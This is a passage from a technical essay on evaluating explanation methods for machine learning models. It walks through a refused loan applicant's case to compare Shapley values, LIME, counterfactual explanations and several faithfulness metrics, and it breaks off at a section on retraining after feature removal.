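# Evaluating explanation methods for AI systems on faithfulness, stability and comprehensibility

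## Explanation methods and the three criteria

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a machine learning model and one of its inputs and returns an explanation of the output, such as why the model scored a loan applicant as a bad risk or labelled a scan as showing a tumour. The field that builds and tests these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. Expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, used rules that people had written by hand, so the program could list the rules behind a diagnosis. A modern model learns from data and may store what it learns in millions of numbers. Even its developers often cannot tell from those numbers why one applicant passed and another failed.

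People want reasons for AI systems' outputs, and in consumer credit the law often requires them. Researchers have developed dozens of explanation methods, but these often give different explanations of the same output, so choosing among them requires a standard of quality. Three criteria cover most of what people ask for: faithfulness (whether the explanation is true of the model), stability (whether it holds up under changes that should not matter) and comprehensibility (whether its audience can understand and use it).

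### Readable models and post hoc explanations

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) lists linear regression, decision trees and additive models, which sum one term per input feature, as "glassbox" models whose structure shows how they reach an output. A black-box model, such as a deep neural network, is usually given a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes for the trained model.

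That remedy is disputed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models from the start. The usual reply is that readable models predict less well, and Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, say that in finance they frequently miss the performance a firm wants. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful columns. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict re-arrest. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes predicts about as well. A credit file is also a table of meaningful columns, so lenders cannot assume that they need a black box.

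Rudin also argues on logical grounds that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. This works against an explanation meant to replace the whole model with a simpler one, but it has less force against a claim about one case. "With a lower card balance you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a model even though it describes very little of the model.

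A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, while a global explanation describes the patterns in the model as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as an example of the local kind, since the applicant wants to know the reasons for that decision. A global explanation suits someone looking for bias. Yeo and colleagues similarly match local explanations to customers and global ones to developers and regulators.

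Writers often use *interpretability* and *explainability* as synonyms. Those who distinguish them tend to apply interpretability to the model and explainability to its results. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes definitions for the field, defines a model as interpretable to the extent that an observer can understand the parts of its structure relevant to a question. It defines a result as explainable if someone can construct an account of it for a particular question and audience. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, also ties explainability to a model's output. But usage is not settled. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability covers both ideas, while *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves explainability for a later step, in which a scientist relates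 what she has found in the model to domain knowledge.

### A refused applicant

Consider a loan applicant whom a lender's model refuses, adapted from an example in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The model predicts default, that is, failure to repay, and gives its prediction in log-odds: the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Higher is worse. Four things in her file count against her:

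- a short credit history and high utilisation (she has drawn most of the credit open to her), which together add 4, though neither adds anything alone;
- a delinquency, meaning a seriously late payment, which adds 3;
- several recent inquiries from other lenders, which add 2.5.

An explanation of a refusal needs something to compare her with. Here the reference profile is an approved applicant with none of these four problems, whose score marks the zero of the scale. The refused applicant scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. With each letter equal to 1 if the problem is present and 0 if not, the whole model is

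$$s = 4hu + 3d + 2.5q$$

where $h$ stands for short history, $u$ for utilisation, $d$ for delinquency and $q$ for inquiries. (The effects are cruder than a real lender's, since adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, but they keep the sums easy.)

The score would be trivial to explain if every factor acted separately. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, that in an additive model each factor's contribution is the difference in its own term between applicant and reference. The product $hu$ is harder to explain because two factors produced 4 points jointly, and someone has to decide how to divide them, since the formula doesn't determine the split.

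### How three methods answer

**Shapley values.** In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Players join one at a time, and each player's share is the rise in the total when she joins, averaged over every possible order. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built their method, SHAP, on this rule, with features as the players and the model's output as the gain.

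The refused applicant's Shapley values are calculated by starting from the reference profile, switching one factor at a time to her value, and averaging what each factor adds to the score over all 24 orders of the four factors. In the order delinquency, history, inquiries, utilisation, the score goes from 0 to 3, stays at 3, then rises to 5.5 and 9.5, so history gets 0 and utilisation gets 4. If history and utilisation swap places, history gets 4 and utilisation gets 0. Delinquency adds 3 in every order, and inquiries add 2.5. History adds 4 in the 12 orders where utilisation has already switched and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 12 × 4 / 24 = 2. Utilisation also averages 2 by the same count. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, and they sum to 9.5.

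The general formula groups the orders by the set $S$ of factors that have switched before factor $i$:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ factors, and $v(S)$ is the score when the factors in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference's. For history, only the four sets that contain utilisation matter. Their weights, 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24, add up to one half, so history's share is half of 4, or 2.

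Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution has three attractive properties, among them that the contributions add up to the output. But the proof takes $v$ as given, and different versions define $v$ differently. In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when one knows only the features in $S$. The example above uses a single reference profile instead. That version, Baseline Shapley, comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), and Nair and colleagues adapted it to loan refusals. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the different versions give very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness proof meaningless.

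The choice of reference matters as much. Suppose the approved profile also has high utilisation, but has a long history and still scores 0. Utilisation then never changes, so it gets 0 and history gets the full 4. The total is still 9.5. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that an exact sum shows that the allocation accounts for the chosen contrast, but not whether that contrast was a good one.

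**LIME.** *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one input. It generates variants of the input by switching off parts of it, runs the model on each variant, weights the variants by their closeness to the original, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Each variant's weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

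Four on-off factors give only 16 variants, so one can fit the line to all of them without random sampling or trimming terms. If $D^2$ is the number of factors switched off, delinquency and inquiries get 3 and 2.5 at every kernel width. History and utilisation each get $4/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is close to 2 for a wide kernel and close to 4 for a narrow one. A narrow kernel in effect measures the result of removing one problem from this applicant's file, and removing either history or utilisation takes away all 4 points.

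| Factor | Shapley, problem-free reference | Shapley, reference with high utilisation | Linear fit, σ = 3 | Linear fit, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Utilisation ranks below both delinquency and inquiries at one width and above both at the other. Real LIME also adds noise through random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for explaining refusals because the refused applicant and the approved reference may be so far apart that no straight line fits the model between them.

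**Counterfactual explanations.** In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) explain a decision by describing a change to the input that would have altered it, without giving each feature a share of the result. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A program finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change to the input that gives the wanted output. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance, and Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since people can alter some things about themselves more easily than others.

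Suppose the lender refuses every score above 6. The applicant would still be refused if she only cleared the delinquency, which would leave her at 6.5, or only removed the inquiries, which would leave her at 7. Lower utilisation alone would bring her to 5.5 and get her the loan, and so would a longer history. A counterfactual explanation that changes one factor must therefore name one of the two factors with the smallest Shapley values. Neither method is wrong, because Shapley values divide a difference in score among the factors, while a counterfactual identifies a change that would reverse the decision.

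### Why there is usually no answer key

A model that recognises cats is simple to test in principle, because people can label the photographs and count its errors, but explanations can seldom be checked this way. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows four methods explaining a single diabetes prediction by one neural network. SHAP counts the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivities along a path from a reference to the input, counts it as evidence for diabetes. There is no known answer to show which is right, because people use these methods on models they cannot interpret directly.

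The features that people mark as important are the wrong standard for testing faithfulness. Rawal and colleagues observe that an explanation of an image is often considered good if it picks out the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region. Such a test measures plausibility, which is how right an explanation seems to people. If a model recognises horses by a photographer's copyright tag, a faithful explanation should name the tag.

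Researchers can build artificial cases instead. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses controlled synthetic settings in which researchers can remove a feature without creating an unnatural input, which is hard to do with real data. They work out what each feature contributed to the prediction from the effects of removing it, whether or not the model had learned the right relationships.

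Even this has limits, as the refused applicant's case shows. Her model is fully known, so a key for it can establish that nothing else in her file matters and that an explanation blaming her postcode would be wrong. But the key can't settle whether utilisation should get 0, 2 or nearly 4 until someone fixes the reference and the question. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the mathematics that every feature attribution depends on such assumptions, and ask researchers to report them along with the numbers. Shanklin and colleagues trace the problem to the explanations themselves, because a list of numbers doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model, and people can therefore judge it against several different claims.

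### Three kinds of evaluation

Without a key, evaluators need other evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort it by how closely it resembles actual use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, loan officers might review refusals with and without explanations while a researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the explanations compared with ones humans have written for the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is the most expensive because it requires experts' time.

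*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations, or say how the input would have to change to alter the output. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, which measures simulatability. Predicting the output is a much more demanding test than choosing a preferred explanation, because participants can prefer an explanation that has taught them nothing.

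*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formula instead of human participants. The formula might count the terms in an explanation, or measure how much the model's score changes when the features named in the explanation are deleted. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such a formula most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure it relies on. Researchers have been less strict in practice. Rawal and colleagues report that one in seven of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

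Running the model and comparing numbers can show whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour (faithfulness) and whether it changes when the input barely does (stability). These tests do not measure comprehensibility, and counting the terms in a refusal letter gives at best a guess at whether the applicant understands it.

### The three criteria, and how each can fail alone

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour. *Stability* is how consistent the explanation remains under changes that should not matter. *Comprehensibility* is how well the intended audience can understand the explanation and use it correctly. An explanation can meet any two of these criteria and fail the third.

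Rudin gives an example of how an explanation can be unfaithful. A model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record, but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, an analyst who fits a simple rule to the model's outputs may get one that gives race as the reason. The rule is easy to understand, gives the same answer every time, and predicts the model's outputs fairly well, but it is unfaithful because the model does not use race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

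The applicant's two counterfactuals, "Lower utilisation would have got you the loan" and "a longer credit history would have got you the loan", are both true of the model and in plain English, but the explanation she gets may be unstable. If the program reports whichever counterfactual its random search finds first, she may get one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, even though neither her file nor the model has changed. The difference matters to her because she can lower her utilisation within months but can only wait for her credit history to grow longer.

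An explanation can be too long to comprehend. If the lender used an additive model with 800 features and reported every feature's exact contribution, the list would be faithful to the model and identical on every run. But Ribeiro and colleagues remark that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no one can reasonably expect a user to understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect each weight. Listing only the top four features would help the applicant understand, but it would omit 796 others that also affected her score.

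## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

A faithful explanation accurately describes the model's behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it slightly differently, as an accurate account of the reasoning process behind a prediction. The difference between behaviour and reasoning process matters below. Under either definition, the explanation has to match the model, regardless of what people think of the explanation or how good the model is.

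### What faithfulness is not

People easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing they find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the important words in a text, but instead highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they get better at telling good answers from bad ones, even though the highlights describe nothing that the model did. The tool would do well in a user study, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is no evidence of faithfulness.

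Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness directly, arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This is right for a black box but too strong as a general rule, since anyone can check an explanation of the refused applicant's score against her lender's formula. Researchers once treated attention weights, which show how much weight a language network gives each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations from "inherently interpretable" models to pass the same tests as post hoc ones.

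Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Suppose the delinquency in the applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. The model still added 3 points for it, so an explanation that lists it is faithful (and useful, because it tells her which entry to dispute). Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) describe a subtler case in *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for scoring explanation methods. The correct answers in a dataset depend on features A and B, but C and D correlate with them, and a model learns to use C and D instead. The model may still predict very well. An explanation that names C and D is correct, although it would not match an answer key drawn up from the data.

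A faithful explanation doesn't have to describe causes in the world either. High utilisation raises the applicant's score, but paying down her cards wouldn't necessarily make her less likely to default. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers seldom state and are true even less often.

The choice of $v(S)$ can determine whether a Shapley value gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If $v(S)$ is SHAP's expected output, a postcode that is correlated with delinquency can receive a share of the score even though the formula contains no postcode. That share is an error for someone who wants to know what the model uses, and it disappears if $v(S)$ is computed with a reference profile instead. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

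Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic can always find an input where the two differ. They ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of input.

### Removing features and keeping them

Most faithfulness metrics change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The refused applicant serves as an example, with calculations made for this reference. Her score is $s = 4hu + 3d + 2.5q = 9.5$. Removing a factor means setting it to 0, its value in the problem-free reference profile.

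DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, propose two metrics for rationales, the explanations that name important features without numbers. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's score when one removes the rationale $R$ from the input. A large fall means that the model depended on those features. *Sufficiency* is the fall when one keeps the rationale and removes everything else, so a small fall is better:

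$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the rationale and $x^{R}$ is the rationale alone. DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class as the score, while the sums here use log-odds.

One rationale consists of delinquency and inquiries, the two factors with the largest Shapley values against the problem-free reference. The other consists of history and delinquency, which have the largest values against the reference that also has high utilisation.

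- Removing delinquency and inquiries leaves $4hu = 4$, a fall of 5.5. Removing history and delinquency leaves only the 2.5 for inquiries, since utilisation adds nothing without a short history. That is a fall of 7, so history and delinquency is the better rationale by comprehensiveness.
- Keeping only delinquency and inquiries leaves 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, a fall of 4. Keeping only history and delinquency leaves 3, a fall of 6.5, so delinquency and inquiries is the better rationale by sufficiency.

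| Rationale | Fall when removed (higher is better) | Fall when only it is kept (lower is better) | Sum of its Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, utilisation | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History or utilisation, with delinquency | 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| History or utilisation, with inquiries | 6.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The conflict comes entirely from the product $hu$. In an additive model the two falls would always add up to 9.5, as they do here for delinquency and inquiries (5.5 + 4), so a rationale that did better on one test would do better on the other. But when a rationale names history and leaves out utilisation, both tests remove the 4 points that $hu$ adds to the applicant's score, and the falls add up to 13.5 (7 + 6.5). Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of each feature's contribution among the assumptions behind tests of this kind, and say that they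 do not necessarily endorse it. Switching to probabilities would not remove the conflict, because each ranking depends on one score per rationale and a higher log-odds always means a higher probability.

A good sufficiency value doesn't mean that the named factors would have been enough for a refusal. Delinquency and inquiries alone give a score of 5.5, and this lender refuses only above 6.

DeYoung and colleagues also compared faithfulness with plausibility on text, using datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They ranked the words of movie reviews by attention weight and by LIME, for the same model. Attention agreed better with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scored 0.259. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking.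 The ranking closer to the human markings was therefore less faithful by this measure. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, LIME scored higher on both plausibility and comprehensiveness.

Turning word scores into a rationale requires choosing how many of the top-scoring words to include. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, an approach they took from research on images.

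### The deletion curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. Their test removes the regions one after another, starting with the most important, and tracks the model's score. A good ranking makes the score collapse early. The metric is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall over the steps:

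$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of steps. One then averages over all the images.

Samek and colleagues ran this test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They replaced up to 100 blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random values. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had helped to devise, did best of the three explanation methods on every collection. It passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Heatmaps made from the model's partial derivatives did worse than a random order on one collection. They suggest that the classifier had not learned from images like those, so small local variations in its output there meant little.

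A sensible-looking map can be wrong, as with the horse and the copyright tag. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. It differs from an 8 partly because it has no stroke on the left, so a map that neatly covers the whole digit fails to explain the classification.

Shapley values against the problem-free reference rank the applicant's delinquency first, inquiries second, and history and utilisation last. Removing the factors in that order produces total falls of 0, 3, 5.5, 9.5 and 9.5, an average of 5.5. Shapley values against the reference with high utilisation rank history first, followed by delinquency, inquiries and utilisation. Removing the factors in this second order produces total falls of 0, 4, 7, 9.5 and 9.5. Their average is 6, the highest possible for any order.

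History and utilisation play identical parts in the formula, yet the top-scoring ranking puts one first and the other last. A ranking that treats them alike can't score as well, because the test removes features cumulatively, and once history is gone, removing utilisation has no further effect.

### Predicting the fall

The metrics so far use at most the order of the attributions, but two others use their values. For example, if history has 2 points and delinquency has 3, removing both should lower the score by about 5.

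Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. One fixes a number $n$ of features, removes different sets $S$ of that size, and correlates the sum of the attributions in each set with the fall in the score:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation}=\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

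One can use all the sets when there are only four factors, but many features make it necessary to sample them, which Bhatt and colleagues admit may give an inaccurate estimate.

The exact Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 for history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries.

- With one factor removed at a time, the falls are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The means are 2.375 for the attributions and 3.375 for the falls. The products of the deviations from these means sum to −0.8125, and the squared deviations sum to 0.6875 and 1.6875. The correlation is −0.8125 / √(0.6875 × 1.6875) ≈ −0.75.
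- With two removed, the sums and falls are those in the table above, where the two middle rows each count twice. The correlation is 1.375 / √(1.375 × 6.708) ≈ 0.45.
- With three removed, the attribution sums are 7.5, 7.5, 6.5 and 7, and the falls are 9.5, 9.5, 6.5 and 7. The correlation is 2.1875 / √(0.6875 × 7.6875) ≈ 0.95.

The same explanation of the same score looks badly wrong, middling or excellent depending on $n$, even though the Shapley values are exact and there is no sampling noise. Removing history alone lowers the score by 4 points, but its Shapley value is only 2, the joint lowest, so the correlation is negative for single removals. Removing three factors always removes at least one of history and utilisation, and the removals that leave one of them in place have both the largest attribution sums and the largest falls in score.

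The correlation also does not detect some obvious errors. For a fixed $n$, adding 1 to every attribution raises every sum by the same amount, so the correlation stays the same even though the attributions no longer add up to the applicant's score.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error, which does catch such mistakes. Their metric, *infidelity*, is

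$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is the change subtracted from the input, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop in the model's output predicted from the attributions, and the bracketed term is the actual drop. Lower scores are better. When $I$ removes on-off factors, the predicted drop is the sum of their attributions.

One rival to the Shapley values is to give each factor the fall that follows from removing it alone, which makes 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. (LIME with the narrow kernel came close to this.) The two explanations score as follows:

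| Factors removed at a time | Correlation, Shapley values | Correlation, single-removal values | Infidelity, Shapley values | Infidelity, single-removal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.75 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 0.45 | −0.34 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Three | 0.95 | −0.92 | 2 | 8 |
| Four | undefined | undefined | 0 | 16 |

The single-removal values exactly predict the effect of removing one factor, but they predict the effect of large removals poorly because they count the 4 shared points twice. When two factors are removed at a time, the explanations score equally on infidelity, but the Shapley values score clearly better on correlation.

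Yeh and colleagues prove this more generally, showing that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of $I$. If $I$ nudges one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the best explanation is the gradient, the model's rate of change in each feature. If $I$ removes one whole feature, the best explanation is the list of single-removal effects. Shapley values are best under one particular weighting of all the possible removals. For four factors, that weighting counts each removal of one or three factors twice as heavily as each removal of two, and it requires the attributions to add up to the total. The choice of $I$ therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues treat this flexibility as a strength, since one can design $I$ for the purpose and derive a new explanation method from it, but readers can learn little from "lowest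 infidelity" unless the changes are stated too.

### Small disturbances

Removing a feature outright can produce an input unlike anything the model has seen. Agarwal and colleagues use random noise instead. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average absolute change in the model's output when one disturbs the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest, and a larger gap is better. The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) disturbs all the others, and a smaller gap is better:

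$$\text{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{noise on top }k}\,\bigl|s(x)-s(x')\bigr|,\qquad \text{PGU}_k=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{noise on the rest}}\,\bigl|s(x)-s(x')\bigr|$$

In the experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, with 100 draws per input. An on-off feature flips with a probability of about 8%.

If each of the applicant's factors flips independently with that probability, PGI is 0.08 × 5.5 = 0.44 for the rationale of delinquency and inquiries, and 0.08 × 7 = 0.56 for the rationale of history and delinquency. The second rationale scores higher, as it did on comprehensiveness.

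PGU adds noise to the factors a rationale leaves out, whereas sufficiency removes them completely, and here the two metrics rank the rationales in opposite orders. If the rationale is delinquency and inquiries, PGU perturbs history and utilisation, each with an 8% chance of flipping. Flipping either or both lowers the output by 4 points, so the average change is 4 × (1 − 0.92²) ≈ 0.61. If the rationale is history and delinquency, PGU perturbs utilisation and inquiries, and the average change is 0.08 × 6.5 = 0.52, which is better because it is smaller. Under PGU, delinquency and inquiries becomes the better rationale only when the flip probability exceeds 37.5%. At low noise, history and utilisation rarely flip together, so their separate 4-point effects nearly add up in the average, whereas removing both lowers the output by only 4 points in total.

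The same sensitivity to the question appears in real credit data. Agarwal and colleagues scored six methods for explaining a logistic regression, a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, on 1,000 home-equity credit applications. Gradients and LIME both reached a PGI of 0.076, while SHAP got 0.045, hardly better than the 0.039 for random numbers.

SHAP may still describe the model correctly. Adding equal noise to every feature changes the output most through the features with the largest weights, and in a logistic regression the gradients are proportional to the weights. SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between this applicant's value and a reference value, so a feature with a large weight gets almost no attribution if the applicant's value is close to the reference. SHAP therefore measures something different from gradients, and arguably what a refused applicant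 wants to know. Yeh and colleagues warned that explanations giving a rate of change and those giving a total contribution capture different things, and that researchers should compare them separately.

PGI can also fail to clearly separate a correct explanation from a wrong one, as Rawal and colleagues show with a two-feature example. Later experiments test the whole family of metrics more systematically.

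### Why the metrics disagree

Such reversals can occur beyond this one applicant. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features and three explanations of one output, where a different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model's score never falls when a feature switches on, so the metrics can conflict even when the model is well-behaved. They then ask what kind of disagreement this is.

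Their tool is a general formula, the *faithfulness functional*:

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

For an explanation $e$ of the score $s$ at input $x$, one draws comparisons $\omega$ from a set or distribution $\nu$. Each comparison supplies a changed input. A test $\ell$ grades the model's response to it, and a rule $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the grades, usually by taking the mean. A choice of all three is a *specification*, written $\Sigma$. The metrics above fit the formula like this:

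| Metric | Comparisons | Test | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | Small squared gap between predicted and actual fall | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Remove sets of one fixed size | Pair each fall with its attribution sum | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | Large fall | One comparison |
| AOPC | Remove top features cumulatively | Large fall | Mean |
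| PGI | Add noise to the top features | Large change either way | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | Small fall | One comparison |
| PGU | Add noise to the other features | Small change either way | Mean |

The argument built on this has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Eight published metrics (these seven, and one that restores features to a blurred image) each split into comparisons, a test and an aggregation, with no change in how they rank explanations.
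2. All eight judge an explanation by the same kind of fact, namely the model's scores at the explained input and at the changed inputs.
3. They differ in the claim that they attribute to the explanation, the range of cases the claim covers, and how strictly it must hold.
4. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and neither a rationale nor a list of attributions fixes its own claim.
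5. The bare requirement of faithfulness is therefore incomplete, and the use of the explanation has to complete it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the applicant's case supports. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that her score would be much lower without them, or that they account for most of the score by themselves. The wording doesn't settle which of these claims about the model she should check. Once someone picks a claim, it can be checked with arithmetic. So the argument doesn't make faithfulness subjective, because an explanation can still be wrong under any given specification.

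Shanklin and colleagues reject two other readings of the disagreement. The first is that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They reply that rival concepts would differ over which facts count, whereas all eight metrics use the model's scores. The second is that the metrics are imperfect measurements of one quantity, like two bathroom scales that disagree about a weight. Better measurement should then make them agree, but the formula recovers each metric exactly, so they define different quantities. The applicant's figures support this, since every score is exact and the rankings still reverse. Shanklin and colleagues concede that some choices, such as the reference values that replace removed features, could count as part of the claim in one setting and as a detail of measurement in another.

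Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument to feature attributions and rationales for single predictions, though they think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations. They leave out tests that alter the model, such as ROAR, which removes features from the data and retrains. Their formula shows where an evaluator has to choose, but not how to choose. For that, they look to the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purposes. They try this approach on US credit notices, where the setting justifies some choices and leaves others open.

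The most serious objection is that the argument assumes part of its conclusion. The formula admits only metrics based on the model's scores, so those metrics naturally share a standard based on scores. Someone who defines faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, can reply that all eight measure the wrong thing. Suppose two lending programs return the same score for every possible file. One computes the score directly from the four factors. The other uses the four factors to estimate the applicant's age and then converts the estimate into the same score. Any explanation gets the same result for both programs on every metric in the table, yet one that leaves out age omits something important about the second program. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption that would rule out such cases, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, but they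 present it as one that existing tests rely on and don't judge whether it is sound.

Shanklin and colleagues partly grant the point. They give the model's internal computation as an example of what a rival concept might be based on, and say their conclusion holds "at least within our scope". The objection therefore narrows the argument, because there may well be a dispute about the concept as well as an incomplete specification. But it gives no reason to expect a single correct metric based on scores, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency give conflicting results for the applicant even when nobody disputes how her lender's program works. A test of internal computation would probably have the same problem, because someone would still have to decide which steps an explanation must mention.

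## Whether faithfulness scores can be trusted

The refused applicant's faithfulness scores are exact because anyone can read her lender's formula, and setting a factor to 0 turns her file into that of another believable applicant. Tests on real models are usually less reliable. They also depend on the model's output for altered inputs, but that output may mean little if the altered inputs are too unrealistic.

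### Inputs unlike the training data

Training doesn't determine how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it learned from. Suppose the lender's file also records age, and the applicant is 19. If her short credit history is replaced with the 20 years of an approved applicant, the file describes someone who opened her first account before she was born. The model will still score this file, but a large change in the score may be due to the odd combination of values rather than the importance of credit history.

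Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled images. A classifier that got 76.68% of the intact images right got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on.

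Removing features without retraining the model can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing features in that order quickly ruined the model's accuracy, as if the ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

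### Retraining after removal
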